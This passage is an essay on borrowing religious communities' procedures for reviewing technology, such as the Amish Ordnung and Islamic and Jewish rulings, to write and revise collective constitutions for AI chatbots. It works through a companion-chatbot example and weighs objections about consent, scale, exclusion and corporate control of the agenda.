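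### Trial use, redesign and regular review

A procedure for changing rules does little good if nobody uses it. Amish districts review their Ordnung twice a year, whether or not anyone has complained. They also tend to watch a technology in use before ruling on it, and sometimes they redesign it, as one settlement did with the black-box phone.

In a collective constitution, a principle that permits a new feature could begin as a trial with a limited number of users. The developer would report the results to the participants who had voted for the principle, and they could keep it, drop it or ask for a different version of the feature. After a fixed period, the permission would lapse unless they reaffirmed it. Safety rules should not lapse this way, because a delayed vote could then end a ban on helping people make bombs.

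Published work already covers parts of this. The committee that Beltoft and colleagues propose would review contested provisions on a schedule, and *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* recommends a review when a model's behaviour conflicts with the experience of the people it affects. The idea that settled permissions should also come up for review, and lapse by default, is an inference from Amish practice. Returning to the original participants is also an inference. It might help in cases like OpenAI's 2025 study, where participants never saw the amendments that came out of their rankings.

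The closest evidence covers only the drafting stage. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) observed 19 workshops in early 2024 where nine mental health experts helped OpenAI draft rules for its models. The experts kept looking for quick ways to test their ideas on realistic conversations. The researchers then built a shared editor that lets people write a rule, see how a model following it would reply, and revise the wording. The team tested it with 22 experts in mental health and law. Compared with a simpler tool, it led to more rules that existing documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec lacked, including more specific advice on when a chatbot should refer someone to a human expert.

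This kind of testing can catch bad wording in an afternoon, but it cannot show how a feature affects someone who uses it for a year, which is closer to what an Amish district wants to know.

Long trials can be hard to end because people come to depend on what they are testing. The Amish accepted many changes by default, and Haredi leaders had to settle for filtering the internet. A company also has little reason to conclude that a popular feature has failed. The developer could reduce this problem by announcing in advance what it will measure, who will analyse the results and which result would end the trial. Some dependence would remain, but participants should consider it anyway, since a feature people would miss may be good for them.

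Regular review can also become a formality, as one report of Amish council meetings suggests. Participants would have more to discuss if they received new evidence before each review instead of only rereading the old rules.

### Facts from experts, values from the public

Interpreting that evidence takes expertise, but expertise gives no one a special right to decide what matters. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy separates the two tasks by letting doctors and engineers join its debates but not vote.

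*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar division of work for chatbots, except that the public makes the value judgments. The paper illustrates the need for it with an imaginary voter, Alice, who compares replies to a user in a health crisis. She wants the user to survive, so she prefers the reply she thinks will help most. If she is wrong about the medicine, her vote will work against her own wishes. Two voters who want the same outcome may also seem to disagree because they make different predictions.

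Konya and colleagues therefore asked the public about objectives and left the detailed rules to experts. About 300 Americans discussed what a chatbot should achieve or avoid in three kinds of conversation about mental health. GPT-4 turned the most widely supported ideas into draft objectives, and about seven mental health experts improved the wording. About 300 people then voted on the result, after which the experts wrote rules to achieve the objectives. One objective was for users to feel reassured and more hopeful, and one rule for achieving it was to point out their strengths.

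Between 96 and 98 per cent of voters supported each set of objectives, and support was at least 92 per cent in every demographic group, including religious ones. An earlier process, which asked people to approve a policy on how a chatbot should behave, had reached 76 per cent support. Konya and colleagues suspect that support was higher this time because the process separated values from predictions. That may have helped, but the objectives may also have been popular because they were general. Hardly anyone is against reassuring people, for example. The participants were also unusually positive about AI, with only 19 per cent more concerned than excited about it, compared with 52 per cent in a national survey. People without a religion were overrepresented.

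Another of their results supports the separation more directly. Experts' personal support for a rule had a weak negative correlation with how useful the rule was for judging a chatbot's replies, while their estimates of whether the rule would serve the public's objectives had a weak positive one. Both correlations come from only 65 replies, so they are suggestive at best.

A collective constitution could list each objective with the rules that serve it and the factual findings behind those rules. People could then reconsider a rule in light of new evidence without reconsidering its objective. Dating the findings would also help, as the fiqh academy's ban on milk banks suggests. The ban rested partly on conditions in 1985 and was not revised until 2025.

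The objection to borrowing this is that facts and values are often hard to separate. Doctors could tell the Academy that a patient's brain had stopped working for good, but not whether this made him legally dead. Experts can also influence a value judgment by choosing what to measure, and in the study by Konya and colleagues, experts directly edited the objectives. The public then voted, so people had a chance to reject the changes.

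Separating questions of fact from questions of value, even imperfectly, can show what a dispute is about. The two Islamic academies that ruled on brain death agreed about withdrawing the ventilator but disagreed about when death takes legal effect, and more research on the brain would probably not have resolved that disagreement.

### A companion for a lonely adult

Suppose a developer has to decide whether a general assistant, which people also use for recipes and spreadsheets, should act as a companion to a lonely adult. The user wants it to ask about his day, remember what he tells it and talk to him like a friend. An amended process could combine the published and inferred methods as follows. The votes and findings in this example are imaginary.

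The developer first asks the public what it wants for lonely people, not whether companion chatbots are a good idea. Large majorities agree that users should feel less lonely, that they should not lose touch with other people, and that adults should make their own choices. These objectives can conflict, so they do not yet settle whether the chatbots are a good idea.

Psychologists and people who work with isolated adults then report what they know. They might explain whether talking to a chatbot still relieves loneliness after six months, whether it replaces time with friends, and whether it affects housebound people differently. They also say where the evidence is poor. They do not say whether a man who is happy with a chatbot and has no friends is living badly, because that is a value judgment.

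Participants next consider some cases. A widower of 80 who rarely leaves home wants to talk to the assistant every evening. A student of 20 has begun turning down invitations so she can talk to it. A divorced man asks it to tell him that it loves him. A language model varies these cases one fact at a time, for example by giving the widower a lunch club that he has stopped attending. Most participants want the assistant to keep the original widower company and to encourage the student to go out. They cite the invitations, not her age, so the developer writes a rule about users who are giving up human company, which also covers the widower who has left his lunch club.

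Some provisions are easy to settle, since hardly anyone wants an assistant that claims to be human or discourages users from seeing their friends. The divorced man's request is more divisive. One group thinks an adult who knows he is talking to a machine should be free to enjoy the fiction. Another, which includes many religious participants, thinks false affection is bad for him even if it makes him happy. The constitution records this disagreement as contested because it remains after the experts' report, comes from a recognisable group and concerns values.

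The second view has more support, so by default the assistant is friendly but does not say that it loves anyone. An adult who disagrees can change the setting. Some people who hold the second view object that this gives the other side what it wanted. They have a point, but the default and the published reasons still support anyone who would rather not change the setting.

The developer also looks for a design that would reduce the risks, as Amish ministers did with the telephone. In the new version, the assistant never starts a conversation, never says it missed the user and never asks him to stay. Once a week it offers to help him arrange to see someone.

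The developer tests this version for six months with adult volunteers, half of whom get the ordinary assistant for comparison. It announces beforehand that it will measure how lonely people feel and how much time they spend with others. It also warns the volunteers that the companion may be temporary, and plans to withdraw it gradually if the trial fails, because some of them will have become attached to it.

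At the review, both housebound and more active volunteers are less lonely than those with the ordinary assistant. The housebound volunteers see as many people as before, but the active ones go out less. Participants reaffirm the feature for people who are housebound. For everyone else, they have to choose between two of their own objectives, which the experts cannot do for them. They decide to extend the trial for another six months and have the assistant offer more often to help users meet people.

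The participants who object to declarations of love have not changed their minds, because they never claimed that users would be unhappy. Their wording stays in the constitution, and the question comes up again at the next review.

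## Where the comparison fails

In the companion chatbot example, a sample of the public decides how an assistant will talk to an elderly widower who took no part in the decision. He never promised to accept it and may not know that anyone made it. An Amish widower who cannot have a telephone in his kitchen knows who made that rule, because he was probably at the meeting where they decided on it.

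### Membership and consent

Amish adults vow at baptism to keep the Ordnung, so a member who disagrees with a decision about chainsaws has already agreed to follow it. Most Jews, Catholics and Muslims belong to their religion from birth or infancy and take no such vow, but the observant among them accept the authority behind a ruling. Chatbot users share no such vow or authority, and accepting the terms of service is a poor substitute because hardly anyone reads them.

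The best reply is that users don't have to obey an AI constitution, because it governs the model. A developer therefore needs less from users than a bishop needs from his members. Users need only have good reason to think that the model treats them fairly, and on Gabriel's account a fair process can provide that. Written reasons and recorded dissent help even when the reader has taken no vow.

However, a fair process doesn't show that the company had the right to run it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that trade, and cites a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. The legal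 scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), writing about published constitutions in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, similarly argues that transparency "is not the same as democratic authorization". The objection about consent therefore still applies to the company's authority, but it isn't a reason to write worse constitutions in the meantime.

### The cost of leaving

A baptised member who leaves the Amish may lose their family through shunning. Some people who leave still keep part of the tradition. Murphy's *She left Amish life. Now millions watch her cook in Amish dress* (2026) profiles Lovina Zook, who presents Amish life to an online audience using technology that her old community forbade.

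A dissatisfied chatbot user can switch to another company's product in a few minutes without losing any friends. A developer could argue that this makes consent less important, since nobody has to put up with a constitution they dislike. But users who can leave easily also have less reason to argue for changes than an Amish member who cannot bear to leave and so has to persuade the neighbours. When those users leave, the developer may never learn why.

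Users also cannot avoid all of AI's effects by quitting or switching products. If a woman closes all her chatbot accounts, her employer may still use AI to decide whom to promote, and her daughter's friends may still confide in a chatbot instead of in her daughter. Religious communities also affect outsiders who have no vote in their decisions, such as motorists delayed by buggies, but these effects are small by comparison.

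One remedy is to let people object after a system is in use. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that citizens make a government legitimate partly through their power to revoke consent, so it calls for ways the public can collectively raise problems with deployed AI systems. If non-users could also file reports, the woman would have some say. But she would depend on the company or a regulator to act on those reports, so the objection still applies to people who never chose the product.

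### Ruling on a member's conduct and ruling on a machine's

When an Amish district bans a device, the ban applies only to its own members, so a mistake affects about 128 people. A mistake in a collective constitution can affect far more people, because the constitution sets how one AI system treats everyone who talks to it.

Some religious authorities do specify how a product or a company should behave, much as an AI constitution does. Star-K gave a manufacturer rules for programming a scooter's Sabbath mode, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy told companies that make medicines from donated milk to let families know who the donors are. But people who don't keep the Sabbath can buy an ordinary scooter, so Star-K's rules don't affect them.

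This difference matters most for the rule that a district should change nothing until its members are united. If they cannot agree to lift a ban, the people it restricts have accepted the procedure. If a developer followed the same rule, a small minority who objected to contraception could stop a chatbot from explaining it to anyone. Near-unanimity is therefore a bad standard for a shared system, even if it suits a congregation.

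Settings for individual users answer part of the objection, but not when the model's conduct affects a third person. In those cases the developer has to impose a single rule on people who disagree. The Amish procedure offers little guidance here, because an Amish district that cannot agree can split.

### Scale and speed

Boyd wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT had 100 million or more users a week. They would form about 780,000 groups the size of an Amish district, and the developer would have to combine all the groups' conclusions into one document. The Amish have no method for doing this because their districts keep separate rules and mostly tolerate the differences.

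The objection about scale still holds, even though software can collect the opinions of a million people. Members of a district know one another. They have seen what a telephone did to the family next door, and they will see the effects of their own ruling. Participants in an online exercise vote on the lives of strangers they know only from a paragraph of description, and a larger sample will not change that.

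The difference in speed is easier to manage. A district may take years to decide on one device, while developers replace their models within months. In Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, the historian Dixie Dillon Lane doubts that even a close community could judge every new form of AI as it appears. She suggests deciding about whole categories first. Once the Amish had rejected owning and driving cars, they had time to work out when a member might ride in one. A school could likewise decide whether generative AI belongs in its classrooms, and then consider exceptions.

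Lane's suggestion works if people choose the right categories. A ban on smartphones did not keep ChatGPT off Amish flip phones. A rule about what chatbots are used for, such as doing a child's homework, will last longer because it applies however the child reaches the chatbot. Rules that depend on what a model can do will become outdated fastest.

### Nobody else to watch

The Amish usually adopt a device well after their neighbours, so they can see its effects first. The delay has been shorter with AI. Amish America describes Amish people in Holmes County using ChatGPT just over three years after it appeared, although an Amish reader commented that ChatGPT's telephone number was "unheard of" to her.

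The rest of the world has no neighbours who adopted the technology first. In *The Amish approach to AI* (Prospect, 2024), a columnist wants academics to learn from the Amish habit of evaluating a tool before adopting it. He had tried a Google program that summarises documents, and feared that if he relied on it he would lose the ability to make unexpected connections between pieces of information. Such a loss might take years to notice, and he couldn't look for it in older scholars because none had spent their careers using the program.

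Developers could create some early adopters by releasing a feature to one group first. This works for effects on individuals, such as whether a companion chatbot makes its users less lonely, but it works badly for effects that appear only when nearly everyone has the technology. A trial with a thousand volunteers cannot show what happens to wages when every firm uses the same AI, or to a town's friendships when every teenager has a chatbot to talk to. The Amish can also wait only because other people don't. If everyone waited, there would be no effects to observe. This objection therefore has no good answer for effects on a whole society.

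### Who is left out

Each religious procedure gives some people the decision and leaves out others who have to live with it.

| Body | Who decides | Who has no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Amish district | Baptised members, under male ministers | Children and teenagers who have not yet joined |
| Orthodox Judaism | Decisors, almost all of them men | Lay people, though they can choose which rabbi to ask |
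| Conservative committee | 25 rabbis | The cantor and lay representatives who sit with them |
| Catholic Church | The pope and the bishops, all men | All women, all lay men and most priests |
| International Islamic Fiqh Academy | Jurists, most of them nominated by governments | The doctors and engineers who advise them, and ordinary Muslims |

Rulings often burden people who had no vote on them. In 1968 nobody who could become pregnant had a vote on whether Catholics could use contraception, and the married women on the commission could only advise. In one Hasidic village, only men could have a filtered smartphone. Pluralists should object if a developer treats such rulings as the values of "Catholics" or "Hasidim", because that ignores disagreements within the community that pluralistic alignment is supposed to respect.

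Defenders of these procedures can answer that many members accept them, including many women, and that outsiders who insist on equal votes are imposing their own values. That is a fair argument for letting a community run its own affairs. It doesn't justify a developer in copying the exclusion, or in assuming that members agree with their leaders when they could lose a school place or their family by disagreeing openly.

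AI developers leave people out too. Huang and colleagues excluded Americans who had never read about or discussed generative AI, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents what was then the largest open collection of human preferences for training models. The collection includes groups in five countries balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education or political leaning. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, complains that the people who make the biggest decisions about AI hold "extremely unrepresentative beliefs", because they reject the idea of God or think humans can build one.

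A company can fix its sample by recruiting better, but a church that believes God reserves an office for men cannot simply open it to women. The objection therefore rules out borrowing the religious rules on who may decide. Written reasons and fixed review dates don't depend on those rules, so any committee could use them.

### Who sets the questions

In its 2025 study, OpenAI asked participants to rank answers it had supplied, then decided itself what to do about their disagreements. According to LLMBase, OpenAI did not adopt two changes that many participants supported. It rejected allowing more political content tailored to individuals, which it considered a risk for mass targeting, and deferred allowing erotica for consenting adults. The first decision is easy to defend, but participants had no say in whether OpenAI's reason was good enough.

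Anthropic's consultations with religious groups do not bind the company. In its announcement, Anthropic says only that it hopes the conversations "might inform" its work on Claude, including the constitution. It also chose the subjects. The Salt Lake Tribune reports that to some participants, the company seemed quite concerned with protecting Claude. That was probably not the concern they had come with. *Beware of trusting AI, we cannot afford to outsource our thinking*, a column in Christian Daily International, argues that how Anthropic asked religious leaders matters more than what it asked them.

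Abiri compares Anthropic's 2023 experiment with its later practice and concludes that the company's research arm showed public input could work, while its product arm "ignored the evidence". That is a little harsh, since the company did seek comments on the current constitution. But commenting on a draft gives people much less power than voting on its contents. Such limited power is typical of the field. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a review that used Arnstein's ladder, a scale of citizens' power in decisions, to classify research on public participation in AI. Most of the research was on the lower rungs, where people receive information or give opinions but don't share control. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a similar scale for AI systems, from minimal consultation to collective control.

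Religious authorities, like AI companies, control the agenda. Paul VI kept contraception off the agenda of the Second Vatican Council, an Amish bishop can delay a question for years, and a small Bureau approves the fiqh academy's topics. But they are less free than a company to drop the rules they work under. Paul VI thought he had no power to change the teaching he inherited. An Amish bishop has to live by the Ordnung he reads out, and one in northern Indiana who resisted kerosene refrigerators lost his position. A company can rewrite its constitution whenever it likes, and the people it consulted cannot remove anyone at the company.

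A company could give up some of this power voluntarily. Before a consultation, it could announce which questions the vote will settle, let an outside body write them, and promise to publish its reasons for any refusal. Forcing it to do more would be difficult in the United States. Frazier (2026) points out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that laws regulating the contents of an AI constitution run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI needs "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026) answers in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for a project to replace people with machines, and doubts that they would. The objection about power is the most serious one for consultations as companies now run them, because a company can adopt every borrowed procedure and still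 ignore the result.

### Boyd's case against a universal "we"

Brian Boyd concludes from this kind of power that communities should make their own choices about AI. His essay in *The New Atlantis* takes the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*, where it means the choices each culture makes about which technologies to adopt. Boyd admires the Amish more for knowing that they are choosing than for what they have rejected.

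Boyd thinks most arguments about AI ethics go wrong in how they define "we". AI companies claim to speak for everyone, and OpenAI's charter declares a duty to humanity. Their critics speak for the people the companies leave out. Boyd thinks these critics often describe real injustices but cannot build a stable order on them, because whoever gains power then faces the same complaint. He proposes a third "we", a community with a shared idea of a good life.

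Boyd's argument against the universal "we" begins with the philosopher John Rawls, who hoped people could reach principles that everyone would affirm by adjusting general rules and judgments about particular cases until they fitted together. Doing this for all of humanity would mean weighing more perspectives than any person could. Boyd accepts that a language model could help, and regards moral graph elicitation as the best attempt so far. His objection draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who wrote that "power lies with those who are able to determine what the alternatives are". Voters and consumers may choose freely, but an elite has already decided which options they get and how to present them.

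Boyd illustrates this with a conversation from the moral graph paper. A parent tells a chatbot that his son hates taking Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders, and that the teachers get angry when the boy doesn't take it. The chatbot suggests talking to the doctor, then asks what a good day at school would look like for the boy. Boyd says he might tell a fellow father to take his son out of the school, and perhaps teach him at home. He doubts that OpenAI would risk bad publicity by letting ChatGPT say that.

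This is a guess about one company's caution, and a chatbot may well mention home schooling, but MacIntyre's point doesn't depend on the guess. Participants can rank only the answers they are given, and even a fair ranking won't show that the best answer was missing.

As an alternative, Boyd proposes that a community start with what it wants to become and then ask which technologies would help. He thinks people already decide this way more than they notice. Parents can much more easily resist a child's complaint that everyone else has a smartphone if the child's friends don't have one. A single family cannot arrange this alone, but it doesn't require all of humanity to agree.

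### The universalist reply

A community can control what its members use, but not how AI outside the community affects them. Boyd partly concedes this, writing that AI would be interested in you even if you were not interested in it. He also wants a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which would protect people only if the major powers observed it. Boyd criticises the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for speaking in universal terms, but if Yudkowsky is right that advanced AI could kill everyone, no community can opt out of that risk.

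MacIntyre's argument also applies inside a community. The ministers of an Amish district agree on their proposals before the members hear them, and Muslim governments nominate most of the jurists who vote in the fiqh academy. Moving a decision from a company to a congregation changes which elite sets the alternatives. This may still be an improvement, since members know their bishop and can argue with him, but Boyd needs to show that it is.

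Many people also have no community of the kind Boyd describes, or have several that disagree. He admits that ChatGPT's users, and even the families in one public school district, may lack a coherent "we". He suggests federalism and subsidiarity, which divide decisions between larger and smaller bodies. That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide for the larger body.

Different traditions may agree on more than Boyd's essay suggests. IF20's *AI Innovation and Human Dignity Discussion Draft* (2026), from an interfaith forum linked to the G20 group of major economies, reports that religious leaders across traditions warn of dangers to relationships, personhood and the conduct of war. Boyd told Camosy, in *One theologian’s work on a Catholic approach to AI*, that he and other scholars are now trying to articulate the hopes for AI that religious communities share, while his institute also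 funds separate projects by Reform Jews, Greek Orthodox Christians and others.

A universal "we" need not be a company, either. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. This would answer the complaint that a company is judging its own product. MacIntyre's objection would still partly apply, because someone would have to write the assembly's agenda and choose its expert witnesses.

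Boyd's argument is convincing for decisions whose effects stay mostly within a community, such as whether its school uses AI tutors. It fails for weapons and anything else that affects people who never chose it. Companion chatbots fall in between, since a church may keep them out of its members' homes but cannot stop its teenagers' friends from preferring chatbots to human company.

### A model for each community

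Boyd also suggests building several wise AIs instead of one, each drawing on a single tradition such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism. A chatbot would not answer certain moral questions until it was clear which tradition the user wanted. He imagines the Vatican, Israel and Bhutan running such projects, so that people would not have to trust Silicon Valley with all of them.

There is some need for this, since *CommunityBench* (2026), which tests how well models fit the values of particular communities, cites evidence that many models lean towards the values of certain demographic groups. There is also a precedent in hardware. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) interviewed the maker of a stripped-down computer for Plain communities, meaning the Amish and similar groups. The computer runs office, design and map software but does not use Windows or Mac. He guesses that he has sold about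 400 a year for 20 years. People lined up to see it when he first showed it at a trade fair in Lancaster County, but some communities banned it for being too close to an ordinary computer, so even a product made for a community may not suit all of it.

A model of a community's values raises the harder question of whose values it represents. Suppose a married Catholic asks a Catholic chatbot whether she may use the pill. It will say no if the developer trained it on Church teaching, but probably yes if the developer used the opinions of American Catholics instead. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that a model's behaviour changes with the choice of raters, the rating scale and how developers combine conflicting ratings. So the designer of a community's model would have some of the power that Boyd wants to take from OpenAI.

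*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* lists further risks. Models asked to speak for a group tend to stereotype it, and a personalised model may only reinforce what its user believes. A community may not have consented to the use of its writings. An anthropologist quoted by Fortune warns that using religion to teach AI morality can favour some traditions and distort others.

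Members with doubts are most at risk. The young Hasidic woman who asked a chatbot about life outside her community could do so because the community didn't control it. If her leaders had controlled it, they might have blocked the answer or found out that she had asked. A developer could reduce this danger by keeping conversations private from religious leaders, letting any user get answers from outside the tradition, and representing the tradition's internal disputes. Some communities would then reject the model, as some rejected the computer.

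A single general model has a related fault. The Cosmos Institute points out that when traditions conflict, Claude reconciles their claims before the user sees anything. With a separate model for each community, a user could at least compare the answers. Community models are therefore worth trying when a user asks for moral advice, but they don't help people affected by someone else's AI.

### Evidence from the survivors

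All these arguments assume that the religious procedures work, but there is little evidence that they do. Researchers can observe only the communities that still exist. Suppose that in 1900, 40 small religious communities reviewed new technologies carefully and 40 did not, and that 10 of each survive. A visitor to the 10 careful ones will find close families and thoughtful rules, and may credit the reviews. But the reviews made no difference to survival, since a quarter of each group lasted. To discover this, the visitor would need records of the communities that disappeared, which are the hardest to find.

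Survival is a doubtful measure of success. The Amish have lasted, and most of their children join the church, but their numbers also depend on large families, and shunning gives baptised members a strong reason to stay. A procedure might preserve a church by making its members content or by making it too painful to leave, and population figures would look the same either way. Boyd offers no evidence on how Amish choices have turned out for the people who live with them.

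No study appears to have compared outcomes in similar communities with and without such procedures. Neighbouring Amish districts that differ over mobile phones do not provide this comparison, because both hold council meetings. Differences in how lonely their members are, or in how many of their children join the church, could reflect the different rulings but not the procedure the districts share.

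AI developers are better placed to find out, because they could run an experiment that no church could run on its members. A company could write several versions of a constitution for the same model, some with decided cases and recorded dissent and some without, and assign users to them at random. After a year it could compare how fairly users thought the model had treated them, including users whose views had lost.
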